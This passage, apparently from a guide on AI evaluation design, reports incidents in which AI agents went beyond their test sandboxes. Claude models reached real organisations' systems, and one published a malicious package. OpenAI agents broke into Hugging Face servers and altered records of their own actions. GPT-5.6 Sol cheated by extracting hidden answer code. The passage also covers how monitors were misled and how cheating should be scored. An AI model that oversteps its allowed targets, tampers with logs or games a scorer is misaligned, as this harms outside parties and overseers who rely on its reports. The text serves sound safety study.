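Anthropic asked Mythos 5 that question because the model had made the opposite mistake. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

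The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to the prompt, everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the exercises, had left the internet connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

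In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Mythos 5 had considered that the internet might be real but decided it wasn't, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to a failure of the harness than of the models' alignment, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in a later assessment. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 followed only 1% of its actions with a clear statement that the evidence pointed to a real system.

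Anthropic also restarted the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added more signs that the system was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. An explicit statement that the computer was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

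These replays are good evidence that what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation had little influence on its next step. They don't reproduce the incident exactly, because another Claude model made up some of the tool results. Mythos 5 was also continuing a history that already contained many of its own questionable actions.

In a simulation of the whole scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was a simulation. They were right, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems.

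Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since added monitoring, hardened its test environments, and set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate all four incidents.

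### Why an instruction is not a limit

The prompt included the sentence "You have no internet access", but nobody had checked that the network blocked access. Even a correct instruction may soon lose its effect. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript with a reminder to leave everything outside the exercise alone, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between.

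The bicycle seller's minimum price of 60 can remain just an instruction, because a sale at 55 harms nobody. A limit that protects other people or the test result has to work even if the participant ignores every instruction.

| What to keep out of reach | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Scorer and stored state | A participant changes its score, or works to satisfy the check instead of doing the task |
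| Answers | Copying looks like solving |
| Credentials | A participant can do whatever the credentials allow, whatever its instructions |
| Live network | A participant finds answers online or harms people outside the test |
| Other episodes | Runs that should be independent share their work |
| Records | A participant changes the evidence of what it did |

Removing direct connections between these things and the agent isn't enough if both connect to the same service. Researchers also have to consider what each service can reach and what would happen if an agent took control of it.

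### The Hugging Face incident

A shared service of this kind was the weak point in OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which agents must turn known software flaws into working attacks and retrieve a flag. The test relied on each agent working alone, without internet access. But agents could install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. The service didn't keep the agents apart or offline, and some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

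Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

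Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues think attempts to understand the scorer mattered more. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts for cheating, so the attack couldn't improve their scores.

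These agents knew they were in an evaluation, and many reasoned about it in detail. Knowing this didn't make them behave better, but their beliefs about the scorer gave them a reason to misbehave more. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a test overstate misbehaviour as well as understate it.

The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different records.

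OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do, and its automated monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover these evaluations. Even so, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and using the internet. In June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team decided not to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these missed warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

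OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and is adding two independent layers of network isolation. It now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

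Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors of this kind on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

The scaffold also affects how agents behave. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside an ExploitGym task when they ran with the system prompt and scaffold from its products. Tests with a bare scaffold may therefore overestimate how often customers would see such behaviour, but the test environment still has to contain any attacks the model attempts in that scaffold.

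Some tests need internet access, so they can't run on a sealed network. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. Such tests need a network that allows connections only to permitted destinations, and someone who can stop the run.

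### Testing whether a model stays within its target

OpenAI turned the incident into a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible cyber task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48.2% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

These figures come from the developer of the models. The drop is far too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but a result of zero doesn't prove that the behaviour is gone. If a model never leaves its target in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

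Astra may also have recognised the test. OpenAI built it after a widely reported incident and has been training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible, so the situation may have been familiar. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring, so if Astra never mentions a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. An outside team could check the result with tasks that look different from ExploitGym but offer the same temptation.

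### How should researchers score a run with cheating?

Cheating can spoil a capability score even if nothing leaves the sandbox. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer.

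| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Each rule for counting cheating measures something different. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 20. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if researchers exclude those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

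The 50% measures how often the model did the work as intended. It may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have been able to solve some of the 20 tasks without cheating. Leaving the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the other 80. That assumption may be wrong, because models may cheat more on hard tasks. For Sol, excluding these runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting cheating as success mainly measures how well the model exploits this particular harness.

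METR's standard rule is the best default for a capability score, provided the report also gives the share of runs in which the model cheated. In the example, a reader who knows that the model cheated on 20 tasks can work out that it would have scored between 50% and 70% without cheating. To narrow that range, researchers can close the loophole and run the tasks again. They should then rerun every model in the comparison, since others may have used the same loophole undetected.

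How often a model cheats also depends partly on the harness. METR believes the rate can vary with the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task. If the instructions don't say that the hidden tests are off limits, one model may treat reading them as cheating, while another may see it as a sensible first step.
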